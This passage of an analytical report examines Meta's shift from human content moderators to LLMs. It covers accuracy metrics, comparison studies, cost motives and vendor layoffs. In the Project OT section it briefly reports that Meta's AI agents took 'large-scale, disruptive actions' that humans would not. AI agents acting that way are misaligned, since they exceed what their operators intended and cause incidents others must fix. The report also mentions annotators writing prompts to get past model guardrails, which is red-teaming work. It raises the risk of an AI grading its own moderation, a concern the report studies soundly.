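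The method also limits what precision can show. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the content that Meta has acted on, and the company calculates the share that broke a rule. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. The measure covers most but not all enforcement actions, and Meta is still extending it, so a change in coverage could shift the result.

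Meta acknowledges that the labellers make mistakes too. If they were wrong about 3% of the time, a system that made no errors would score only about 97%. These mistakes matter more as the systems improve, because human labels are accurate enough to show that a system is wrong in 30% of cases but poorly suited to comparing two systems with error rates of 9% and 8%.

If Meta reports precision only as an average over months, the figure can also hide sudden failures, such as the late-2025 bug that briefly more than doubled wrong removals. At the third quarter's rate, a doubling would mean more than half a million extra wrong removals each day. If it lasted three days, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3%, and few readers of the report would have noticed without Meta's disclosure. Meta did not say how long the bug lasted, which rules it affected, or whether it was in an older system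 or a new one. Tests before launch might not catch such a bug, so a system can pass them all and still not be "consistently" better than human reviewers.

### AI as its own examiner

Precision is silent on violations that Meta leaves up. For those, the company relies mainly on prevalence estimates from labelled samples.

In its report on the first half of 2026, Meta attributed an improvement in prevalence to LLMs for the first time. On Facebook, content that broke the rule on adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop of about three views in every 10,000. Meta said it achieved this "by deploying LLMs to close enforcement gaps".

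Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributed the rise to world events, which is plausible because wars and attacks produce graphic footage. But the Facebook figure had already been 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter of 2025, before Meta lowered it by adjusting its detection technology. Repetitive review of graphic content is one of the jobs Meta chose for AI, and the prevalence figures so far show no sign of improvement there.

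The reported fall in nudity appeared in the first report due to reflect Meta's use of AI in measuring prevalence. It would be good evidence if the measurement had stayed the same, but Meta did not state in its overview whether AI had labelled the samples. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the fall came from better enforcement and how much, if any, from a new way of measuring.

A change of labeller can easily produce a difference of that size. Let p be the true prevalence, d the share of violations that the labeller detects, and f the share of innocent views that it wrongly labels as violations. Then:

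measured prevalence = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose true prevalence is 0.10%, and the AI detects 90% of violations and wrongly labels one innocent view in 1,000. Measured prevalence would be 0.09% + 0.10%, or 0.19%. This is nearly double the true figure, because innocent views are so much more common than violations. If the AI instead raised no false alarms but detected only 50% of violations, measured prevalence would be 0.05%, half the true figure.

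The second case is more worrying for Meta's plan because a model that both removes posts and labels the sample will tend to miss the same violations in both jobs. A human labeller with different weaknesses would catch at least some of them.

AI can be a reasonable way to measure violating content. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms need to update these measurements often enough to spot new problems and trace their causes, which is difficult if people have to label every item. The system they describe at Pinterest uses an LLM to label content and checks its labels against a gold set, a collection of items with trusted labels, so that Pinterest can estimate d and f and correct for them. Meta could do the same, and publishing how often its AI labels agree with a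 human gold set would remove much of the worry about self-grading.

### A comparison outside Meta

Few published studies test LLMs and professional reviewers on the same posts. The most directly relevant is *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), by Levi, Levi and colleagues, who work for Zefr, a brand-safety company. Such companies keep ads away from videos that advertisers consider unsuitable. They typically sell a mixture of human review and machine learning, and the paper recommends this combination, so the researchers have a commercial interest in the result.

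Researchers collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The videos were in a dozen languages, and about 65% were not in English. Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video. Six models from Google, OpenAI and Meta received the same footage, with the title, description and a transcript, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol. The researchers did not train the models for the task.

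The paper's main score, F1, combines precision with the share of violations caught and has a maximum of 1. Human reviewers scored 0.98 and the best models scored 0.91. To show what the models got wrong, the table converts the paper's scores into approximate numbers of videos, rounded to the nearest five. It leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model with results similar to those of the other Gemini models.

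| | Safe videos wrongly flagged (of 677) | Risky videos missed (of 823) | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 15 | 25 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 155 | 20 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 115 | 40 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 125 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 145 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 105 | 115 | 0.86 | $459 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer risky videos than the human reviewers but wrongly flagged about ten times as many safe ones, so an announcement that quoted only its detection rate would have made it look better than the reviewers. GPT-4o wrongly flagged fewer safe videos than Gemini but missed far more risky ones, especially in the category for death, injury and military conflict, where it caught only 64%.

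The false alarms would matter even more on a real platform, because more than half of the videos in this set were risky, whereas most Facebook posts break no rule. Suppose 1% of 10,000 videos were violations and the error rates stayed the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash would catch 98 of the 100 violations but wrongly flag about 2,300 videos that broke no rule. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct, compared with about a third of the human reviewers' flags. Platforms avoid this problem by sending reviewers mostly posts that already look suspicious, so a fair comparison has to use the same mix.

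The design favoured the human reviewers in one respect. A senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their decisions, and people tend to agree with a finished decision when they check it. Where the colleague did not check, the reviewer's answer counted as correct, and a model that disagreed was marked wrong. In one case, a reviewer failed to recognize a clip of Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as violent content. Every model got it right, and the senior colleague corrected the label. There may have been similar errors that nobody corrected, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 100 videos.

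The way the researchers combined the answers may also have hurt the models' results. A video counted as risky if the model answered yes to any question in the category, so false alarms added up. With five independent questions and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a model would flag about 23% of safe videos, which happens to be Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate. A single question about the whole category, or some training, might have worked better.

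Levi and colleagues found that the models generally did worse outside English, but they did not give separate scores for each language. All six models classified a Japanese-language video about caffeine addiction as drugs, alcohol or tobacco. Some errors on English videos were just as crude. Two models took a video called "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, to be about drugs.

The earlier studies that Levi and colleagues review, mostly of text, had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues found that LLMs detected toxic language better than traditional classifiers, while Kolla and colleagues found that LLMs struggled with complex reasoning about rule violations on Reddit. An LLM can therefore be clearly better than older software without matching a trained person.

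None of this refutes Meta's claim. The newest video in the Zefr study dates from March 2025, and models have improved by several generations since then. Meta has also trained its systems on its own rules and past decisions, whereas Zefr used general models without customizing them. A tuned system in 2026 quite plausibly makes somewhat fewer mistakes than the average reviewer. The study is more useful as a warning about averages, since the same model could make fewer errors of one kind than people do and far more of the other.

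The cost difference depends less on the date. Human review cost about 65 cents a video, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite about 2 cents. At that price a platform might prefer the AI even if it were somewhat less accurate, which is a reason to want accuracy figures from someone with no financial stake in the choice.

### Differences between rules and languages

Meta's European data show how much an average can conceal. For its older automated systems, the company reports an automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram together, it was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, by language, it was:

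| Language | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

Every EU language in Meta's list had a higher reversal rate than the 4.1% headline figure, so that figure must also include a lot of other material with few reversals. It would have given someone posting in Italian a very misleading idea of the system's reliability.

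A low rate does not prove good moderation, because Meta reverses few mistakes that nobody contests. The system may have been more accurate in Slovenian, or Slovenian users may have appealed less often. Meta calls the rate only a rough indicator. Even so, a range from 6% to almost 25% is too wide to ignore, and it does not follow the usual pattern, in which systems do best in English and worst in smaller languages. Italian and Spanish have plenty of training text. Meta has not published an equivalent table for the new systems, so it is impossible to tell whether they have narrowed the range.

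The share of successful appeals varies just as much by rule. In the same period, Meta restored the post in about 55% of appeals over nudity and 54% over fraud, compared with 17% for bullying and 16% for threats and incitement. Software had made nearly all of the nudity removals, and people had made most of the removals for bullying and threats. The second reviewer's task also differed between these rules, so the rates don't establish that people were more accurate. A second reviewer can easily see that a classifier mistook a beach photo for pornography, but one who is unsure about an insult may let the first decision stand.

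When users challenged Facebook's decision to leave up a post they had reported, Meta removed the post in about 10% of cases (190,252 out of 1.94 million). Having an LLM and a human reviewer each judge the same set of these complaints would be a good test of whether the AI finds violations that people miss.

### What "consistently better" would require

Meta wrote on its companion page to the March announcement that it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently beaten existing systems "in all of our tests". An average gain of 13% does not show that Meta has met this standard, because the average can be positive even if the AI did worse in some tests. Employees told the Financial Times that Meta's performance measures were inadequate, which Meta denies.

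A convincing test would start with a random sample of posts from the normal review queue, plus some that nobody had flagged. The AI and ordinary reviewers would judge each post separately, with the same context. A panel of experts would decide the correct answer without knowing who had made which decision. The panel should not see the AI's written reasons, because a fluent explanation can persuade people that a doubtful decision was right. If the experts disagree, the post has no clear answer, and Meta should report it separately instead of counting it as an error by either side.

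By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7% would require a sample of about 7,900 removals by the AI and the same number by people. Repeating that for every rule in 80 languages would be impractical. Large failures can be found with much smaller samples. If the AI was wrong 20% of the time in a language where people were wrong 10% of the time, about 200 decisions from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Meta could therefore check each major language for serious problems at modest cost, and keep the large samples for the rules that affect most users.

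A fair comparison would also need to weight errors by how much harm they do. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, of which five are serious, such as missing a credible threat, and each serious mistake does 50 times as much harm as a minor one. The total harm is 5 × 50 + 95, or 345. If the AI makes 87 mistakes and eight are serious, the total is 8 × 50 + 79, or 479. The AI would do 39% more harm despite making 13% fewer mistakes. People will disagree about the right weights, which are a matter of judgement, but a simple count also involves a choice of weights, because it treats a missed death threat and a wrongly deleted joke as equally harmful.

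Then Meta would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or rewrote a rule, or when a war changed what people post. It should also compare the AI with the whole earlier process, including older software and appeals, as well as with a single reviewer. If the new process corrects fewer mistakes on appeal than the earlier one did, users could be worse off even if its first decisions are more accurate.

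Outsiders cannot currently compare the decisions of AI systems and human reviewers, because the public data does not reliably show which of them made each decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million of these records, from eight platforms in the second half of 2025, with the platforms' own reports. It finds problems with the consistency and completeness of every platform's data, including Facebook's and Instagram's. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but the matching database records did not describe the decisions as fully automated.

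Better labels would not be enough, because the records contain only metadata. A researcher can see that Facebook removed a post for hateful conduct on a certain day but cannot read the post. The DSA also lets approved researchers request data from platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues report that these requests have met substantial barriers.

Aswad and the other co-chairs of the Oversight Board have asked Meta to publish the results of its tests and its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. They want to see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and they have offered to have the Board assess the systems independently. Meta could give the Board a sample of posts with the AI's and the reviewers' decisions, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary to protect users' privacy.

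## How far has the replacement gone, and is the reason quality or cost?

The Financial Times reported on 25 June 2026 that LLMs had replaced about 50% of Meta's human review requests, presumably posts and ads that would otherwise have gone to a person. Meta planned to reduce human involvement further by the end of the year, and the cut might exceed 90% for certain types of content. 凤凰网科技 attributes these figures to four people familiar with the matter. Social Media Today wrongly attributes the 50% to Meta.

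### What the 50% and 90% refer to

Several outlets misread the 90% goal. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* describes it as replacing more than 90% of Meta's "content review employees" for certain types of content, but the figure refers to a share of the work. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, omits the limit to certain types of content and describes the goal as more than 90% automation overall. Social Media Today expected AI to make virtually all decisions about posts and ads.

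Requests for human review are only a small part of moderation. Most posts never reach a reviewer, and in the first half of 2025 software already made 81% of Facebook's removals in the EU. If LLMs had taken on half of the removals that people still made, the human share of removals would have fallen from 19% to about 10%. This estimate is rough because reviewers also look at many posts they leave up.

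It is also hard to infer the total from a goal that covers only certain types of content. If those types made up a fifth of all requests and LLMs handled 90% of them, while everything else stayed at 50%, LLMs would handle 58% of all requests at the end of the year. If those types made up three-fifths, the total would be 74%.

The outlets also disagree about what changes by 90%. The Ukrainian business news site Економічна правда, in *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, describes a fall of more than 90% in human review, while The Decoder describes a rise in the LLMs' share to above 90%. The two are equivalent if the fall is measured from all the work that people did before. If it is measured from the half that people still had in June, a 90% cut would leave them only 5% of the original requests.

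LLMs probably take the easy cases first, so giving them half of the requests removes less than half of the jobs. If half of all requests take a reviewer 30 seconds each and the other half take 90, handing over the quick half saves only a quarter of the working time. The 23% fall in Meta's EU moderation staff between its last two counts would fit this pattern, though it may have other causes.

### When LLMs took over the first half

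The change much more likely happened in 2026 than in 2025, the year The Decoder gives. 凤凰网科技 and Економічна правда both write that Meta replaced the first half "this year". Bloomberg Law reported in March that Meta had only recently started testing more advanced systems, and in a November 2026 statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, Meta said it "began experimenting" with them "earlier this year".

Some of the 50% may come from earlier use, since Meta was already using LLMs to clear some posts from the review queue in 2025.

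Meta's progress since June is harder to judge. Its November statement gave no new figure for the share of reviews that AI handles, so it doesn't show whether Meta is on course to meet its end-of-December goal.

### Faster than "the next few years"

The Financial Times published its story 14 weeks after Meta's March announcement. According to 凤凰网科技, Meta had sped up its plans, and the deadline for the 90% goal was about nine months after the announcement.

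The two timetables are compatible if most review requests concern a few rules and a few large languages. Meta could then automate half of the requests quickly and still need years for the rest. But if LLMs took over most of that half between January and June, either the LLMs met the March condition very quickly or Meta did not apply it strictly. Outsiders cannot tell which without the test results for each rule and language.

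heise online reports internal criticism that the rollout was too fast and lacked metrics for judging the systems' performance. Meta rejects that criticism. The Decoder cites one insider who said the models still removed harmless content or shadow-banned it (hid it from other users without telling its author). The insider also said there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout.

An employee who sees bad removals can't tell from those alone whether the AI makes more mistakes than people did, because human reviewers also removed harmless posts. The complaint about metrics is more serious, because without good metrics Meta's managers couldn't tell either.

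A fast rollout makes measurement harder because some of the best evidence arrives late. Users take time to appeal, and a missed violation may be found only when someone reports it or it appears in a prevalence sample. If Meta moved half of its review requests in six months, it probably expanded some systems before it had seen the full results of earlier steps. The switch from Gemini to Muse Spark would have made measurement even harder.

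### How much Meta could save

The Financial Times's sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year across the review of both ads and posts.

The estimated saving of $2 billion a year also looks too large to come from vendors' reviewers alone. In January 2022 Meta's partners employed just over 15,000 reviewers. Replacing all of them would save that much only if Meta were paying about $133,000 for each one, which seems high for work that it partly sends to low-wage countries. The vendor workforce may have grown since then, or the estimate may include Meta's own staff or reviewers it would otherwise have added. Meta's quarterly results divide its costs into four broad categories and do not list vendor payments separately, so they cannot be used to check the estimate.

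The savings will also take time to appear. heise online reports that Meta is cutting vendors by not renewing their contracts, so it may keep paying for some reviewers after an LLM has taken over their work.

Even $2 billion a year is small next to Meta's spending on AI. In July Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year. In 2025 it had planned to spend up to $72 billion, according to Horwitz and Tham's Reuters report on Meta's scam ads. At the lower end of the 2026 forecast, $2 billion would cover less than six days of spending, so Meta could not finance its AI programme by replacing moderators.

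The saving looks much bigger relative to Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending. Free cash flow was $43.59 billion in 2025, but it fell to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, from $8.5 billion a year earlier. An extra $500 million a quarter would have raised the second-quarter figure by almost two-thirds, before tax.

Legal settlements have added to the financial pressure from AI spending. Meta (2026) reported that its costs in the third quarter of 2026 rose 68% from a year earlier and its operating margin halved to 20%. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, blamed both settlements and AI spending for the squeeze on profit and cash. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) puts the settlement with nearly all US states at $18 billion. Meta would therefore have had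 reason to look for savings this year even with a smaller AI budget, though it reached the settlement after speeding up the moderation plan.

### The May layoffs and Project OT

On 20 May 2026 Meta laid off roughly 8,000 people, about 10% of its employees, and the severance cost $1.18 billion. These layoffs were separate from the cuts to vendors. Reviewers at Accenture or Covalen work for those companies, so Meta does not include them in its headcount or among the 8,000.

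Employees told the Guardian that the layoffs affected moderation inside Meta. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. In Harrison Dupré's summary, some teams kept two-thirds of their staff, which would be a much smaller cut, but Heer reproduces the original wording. If the employees are right, the cuts conflict with Meta's March statement that it would strengthen its internal workforce as it relied less on vendors.

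The layoffs were part of a wider plan called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. Reuters described it in an August investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), based on internal documents and interviews. Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up the plan in January. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would oversee them. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with rounds of layoffs in May and November.

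Hours before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. Reuters could not establish why. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week as the layoffs.

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and was partly meant to cut costs, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The company said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce and that the scenarios always included moving people to other jobs. People familiar with the planning told Reuters that Meta intended to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers, according to TechSpot.

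Meta declined to say which units faced the deepest cuts, so the project does not show why the company automated moderation. But it does show that Meta was trying to save money in the same months by replacing people with AI elsewhere in the company. That makes it more likely that savings played some part in the moderation decision.

Project OT's results are another reason to be cautious about the 50% figure. Changes to Meta's internal code rose 220% in a year, while new or improved features that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time employees spent on them rose 70%. An internal post from April complained of agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta declined to comment to Reuters on the figures.

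Judging posts is very different from writing software, so this is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI moderation. It is more useful to compare how much work AI did with how much users benefited. The 50% figure measures only how much work LLMs have taken over, so it would be just as high if their decisions were worse.

Zuckerberg has acknowledged some of these problems. In June he said Meta had made "mistakes" in its AI workforce shift (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). In July he told employees that agents had not "accelerated" as quickly as he had expected, and predicted improvement within three to six months.

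### Meta's case for quality

Meta denies that it is changing moderation to save money. Економічна правда reports that the company says it wants to make better use of a fast-developing technology. In March, according to EMARKETER, Meta said it aimed to catch violations faster, stop more scams and make fewer "over-enforcement mistakes". If its average test results are sound, Meta has a good reason to use the systems regardless of cost.

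Meta's work on scams is some evidence for its account, because catching scam ads can cost it money. Horwitz and Tham quote filings in which Meta says that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect may be material. A company concerned only with short-term profit would have little reason to build a better detector. But they also describe pressure from regulators to do more about scams, and Meta might improve its detection to avoid penalties.

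Social Media Today suggests a further commercial motive. If Meta wants to sell AI to other companies as a way to reduce staff costs, it helps to show that AI can do the work at Meta. Zuckerberg told investors in July that AI was creating "entirely new enterprise opportunities". This motive might also partly explain why Meta wanted to replace its moderators with its own model instead of Google's, although controlling the model has technical advantages too.

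### What evidence would separate the motives

Quality and cost can both be real reasons. When an AI system is more accurate and cheaper than people, a company will adopt it whether it cares only about accuracy or only about money. The two motives lead to different decisions only when the more accurate option is also more expensive.

| | AI costs less than people | AI costs more than people |
|---|---|---|
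| AI is more accurate | Both motives favour AI | Quality favours AI; cost favours people |
| AI is less accurate | Cost favours AI; quality favours people | Both motives favour people |

At the prices in the Zefr study, a company could have a strong financial reason to use AI even where it is less accurate than people. Moving 1,000 decisions from people to one of the cheaper models would save about $630. If the AI made 120 mistakes where people had made 100, the company would save $31.50 for each extra mistake. The switch would make financial sense unless the company thought each extra mistake cost it more than that. Meta's own costs will differ.

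The rules and languages where the AI does worse than people are the best evidence of whether Meta's reason is quality or cost. If Meta keeps paying reviewers there, it is putting quality ahead of savings, but if it lets their contracts end anyway, cost is the better explanation. Comparing the test results for each language with the dates on which Meta stopped using its reviewers would help distinguish the two.

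Meta could also show that it cares about quality by using AI for checks that nobody did before, since these checks add to its costs. Catching the 5,000 scam attempts a day that its review teams had missed may be an example. If the total number of posts under careful review rises as AI takes over, Meta is using at least some of the new capacity to improve moderation. Savings are the more likely reason if that total stays the same while spending falls.

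If Meta mainly wanted better decisions, it would probably spend some of the money it saves on expert reviewers, appeals and audits in languages its AI handles poorly. The Guardian instead describes shrinking in-house teams, which suggests that cost is the main reason. But its account relies on unnamed employees, and Meta may have added staff elsewhere.

On current evidence, quality and cost probably both matter. The models have improved enough to make the change reasonable, but better quality alone does not explain why a plan for "the next few years" moved so quickly within months. Savings could plausibly explain the pace, but so could Meta's wish to prove its own technology.

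Meta's internal planning documents could show whether quality or cost mattered more. They would support Meta's account if managers chose the 90% goal after tests had shown that the systems were ready for those types of content, and the Financial Times's sources if managers took the number from a budget and ran the tests afterwards.

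## What has happened to the outsourced workforce?

Four of Meta's vendors have cut, or announced plans to cut, about 5,000 jobs on Meta work since April 2025. The largest cut came almost a year before the March 2026 plan. Many of the later cuts affected annotators, who help train AI systems, rather than people who moderate live posts. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many reviewers AI has replaced.

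### Covalen in Dublin

In November 2025 Covalen told staff that it wanted to make about 400 of its roughly 2,000 workers redundant, according to The Irish Times' *Communications union seeks meeting over proposed job losses at Meta contractor Covalen*. Everyone at risk was on a long-term Meta project, and The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that they worked in a Meta building. Covalen said that demand changes and the business has to scale "both up and down". A month earlier Meta had announced in the US that it would cut some moderation roles because of advances in AI. The Communications Workers' Union (CWU), which has more than 300 members at Covalen, called the Dublin cuts a "ripple effect".

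Covalen found other work for about 100 people, so about 300 lost their jobs. Most of the cuts affected AI annotators, according to *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025), a factsheet from Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large job losses. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* reported that the people who stayed mainly had longer service or spoke a European language in demand. Covalen offered the others only the legal minimum redundancy pay. Strikers complained that the company gave no help to Asian colleagues who might have visa or work permit problems after losing their jobs.

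CWU members went on strike in January 2026. The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* describes this as the first strike in Ireland's tech sector. CWU (2026) announced action on 15 and 16 January and asked for union recognition, better redundancy packages and a review of pay.

On 27 April, less than six weeks after Meta announced its plan, Covalen told staff that another 720 jobs were at risk. The Journal reported that more than 500 were in annotation and the rest in moderation, quality analysis and management. Managers attributed the cuts to "business conditions" rather than performance. The proposed total later fell to 704, of which a union representative said over 500 were definite, according to RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts*.

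The union called strikes for 15, 22 and 29 May. On 29 May, more than 150 people marched from Covalen's offices to Meta's European headquarters, according to WIRED's *‘We’re Just Getting the Crumbs Here’*. By then Covalen had moved some of the affected staff into other roles. A week earlier, workers had said that no more than 20 people had been offered such moves. The remaining jobs were due to end in late June. It is unclear how many people eventually left, or whether Covalen improved its terms at the last minute.

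The CWU says the two rounds together would cut Covalen's headcount by almost half. That is right for Dublin, where about 1,000 of 2,000 jobs were affected. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) also lists 2,500 staff in Limerick, which would lower the share for all of Ireland to about 22%. An earlier Eurofound factsheet gave 2,000 staff for both cities combined, so the national share is uncertain.

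AI could have taken over moderation in at most about 220 of the 720 jobs, because more than 500 were in annotation. The 220 also includes quality analysts and managers. WIRED reported that the annotators checked output from Meta's AI models for illicit content and wrote prompts to try to get past the models' safety guardrails. Meta evidently wanted less of this work from Covalen, but it may have finished the project, automated the labelling or moved the work to another vendor. None of these would mean that AI now reviews posts the annotators used to review.

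The two jobs can overlap. The Journal describes annotators who also remove harmful content from platforms. Eurofound links the April round to Meta's plan to rely less on outside moderators, but its factsheets draw on press and company reports, so they are not independent evidence.

### The severance dispute

Under Ireland's Redundancy Payments Acts, a redundant worker receives two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one extra week, with a week's pay capped at €600. A worker with less than two years' service does not qualify. The Journal's summary of the rule leaves out the extra week.

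The CWU puts the average salary for AI workers at outsourcing firms at about €32,000, or €615 a week, which is just over the €600 cap. After three years, a worker on that salary would get two weeks' pay for each year plus one extra week, all at the capped rate, for a total of €4,200. A worker with eighteen months' service would get nothing.

Meta made about 350 of its own Irish staff redundant in the same month. The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026) gives their terms as 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. The table applies each set of terms to a €32,000 salary, assuming that Meta counts only completed years and does not cap the weekly pay used in the calculation.

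| | Three years' service | Eighteen months' service |
|---|---|---|
| Covalen's offer | €4,200 | Nothing |
| Union's demand | €8,400 | Some payment, amount open |
| Meta's terms for its own staff | About €13,500 | About €11,100 |

The gap is widest for people with short service, which included most of the affected Covalen workers. About 400 had no entitlement. An open letter from a committee of 20 elected workers said that 58 of these workers would miss the two-year mark by a few weeks. According to the union, Covalen dated the 30-day consultation from the video call on 27 April, while the workers argued that it could not begin until their representatives met management a week later. The dispute over notice mattered financially because a slightly later leaving date would have given some of the 58 a payment of around €3,000 (five weeks at the cap) instead of nothing.

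Covalen could probably have afforded to offer more. If the 300 or so workers who qualified had three years' service on average, doubling their payments would have cost about €1.3 million, and giving the other 400 four weeks' pay each would have added about €1 million. Together that is less than a tenth of the €26.1 million profit that Covalen's parent company, CPL, made in 2024, though CPL was about to lose some of the work behind that profit and had warned of a restructuring in late 2025. The Journal reported that Accenture and Genpact, another outsourcing firm, had offered enhanced packages to workers they laid off in Ireland.

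The workers had little leverage. Irish employers don't have to recognise a union, however many of their staff join. Michael Doherty, a law professor at Maynooth University, told WIRED that the "big weakness" was being unable even to get an employer to sit down. Covalen staff said the company also refused to engage with the Workplace Relations Commission and the Labour Court, the state bodies that handle such disputes. Covalen maintained throughout that it was consulting staff directly and meeting its legal obligations.

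### The six-month "cooldown"

Meta's policy bars people who have worked on its projects for one vendor from working on them for another for at least six months. John Bohan, a CWU organiser, told The Irish Times that recruiters had approached Covalen and Accenture workers, then dropped them after learning they came from a Meta contract. Amine Mouhouvi, an annotator, told WIRED that he had moved from France for the job and learned a month later that Covalen would lay him off. The policy then barred him from other Meta contractors until the end of the year.

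Meta described the cooldown to WIRED as an industry standard. Industry sources told The Irish Times that a laid-off worker can join another contractor at once so long as the work isn't for Meta. That is true, but it doesn't help much if, as the union argues, many of the jobs are on Meta projects. These workers' main marketable skill is knowing Meta's rules and tools, and the policy stops them from using it to find work right after they are laid off.

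The policy might normally keep vendors from poaching one another's trained staff, but it seems to achieve little when the vendor has ended the job. Meta would lose very little by waiving it for people made redundant, and this is the only union demand that Meta could grant without involving Covalen.

### Telus in Barcelona

The Barcelona case began before Meta announced any plan to replace vendors. Telus International, a Canadian company, had moderated content for Meta there since 2018, in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. In April 2025 Meta ended the contract, and Telus put as many as 2,000 people on paid leave, Reuters reported (Landauro, *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*). Telus eventually laid off 2,062 people under a package it agreed with the main unions.

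A smaller union, FIST, rejected the deal and sued Telus and Meta. The case came before a Barcelona court on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). FIST alleges that the layoffs were retaliation. More than half of the workers had already started legal action over pay, which varied with the language they worked in, and some had complained about the psychological effects of the job. The union wants the court to annul the layoffs and have the staff rehired.

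Lawyers for the two companies replied that the layoffs had an economic cause, because the contract covering the Barcelona staff had ended. FIST responds that Telus still provides services elsewhere in Europe. The court gave no date for its decision.

The companies' account explains why Telus acted but not why Meta ended the contract. Meta is unlikely to have replaced this many reviewers with AI, since its language models were only just starting to outperform people in a few areas. Meta cut back automated detection that January, which would have reduced the need for reviewers. It may also have sent the work to other sites. In August 2025, after the Barcelona centre had lost its contract, Meta still had more than 5,000 reviewers working in Spanish or Portuguese. That number fits relocation or reduced demand better than replacement by AI.

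### Cuts at other vendors

Sama, in Nairobi, made the largest cut after the March announcement. On 16 April 2026, it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work. Sama had stopped moderating for Meta in 2023, and AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that it had since concentrated on services such as labelling data for AI.

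The reasons for the Sama cut are disputed, but neither side blames automation. Reports had emerged in March that Kenyan annotators had to watch intimate footage recorded by people wearing Meta's smart glasses. Meta attributed its decision to a failing by Sama, according to GhanaWeb (2026). A former worker who is suing both companies claims that Sama declared the jobs redundant after staff objected to the material and news of the project leaked.

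In November, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Accenture streicht 950 Stellen für Meta in Portugal*, on the German trade site Dr. Web, that by January Accenture would cut 950 jobs in Lisbon that serve Meta. These cuts are the closest in time to Meta's end-of-year automation goal, so they could turn out to be the clearest case of replacement. To establish that, Accenture or Meta would have to disclose how many of the 950 were reviewers and where their work has gone.

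| Vendor | Date | Jobs | Work | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telus, Barcelona | April 2025 | 2,062 | Moderation | Meta ended the contract |
| Covalen, Dublin | From November 2025 | About 300 | Mainly annotation | Changing demand |
| Sama, Nairobi | April 2026 | 1,108 | Mainly annotation | Meta ended the contract |
| Covalen, Dublin | From April 2026 | 704 proposed | Over 500 in annotation | "Business conditions" |
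| Accenture, Lisbon | By January 2027 | 950 | Unclear | Unclear |

Vendors have announced about 2,760 of these job losses since Meta published its plan. Roughly 1,600 were in annotation, which leaves at most about 1,150 in moderation, including the 950 unexplained losses in Lisbon.

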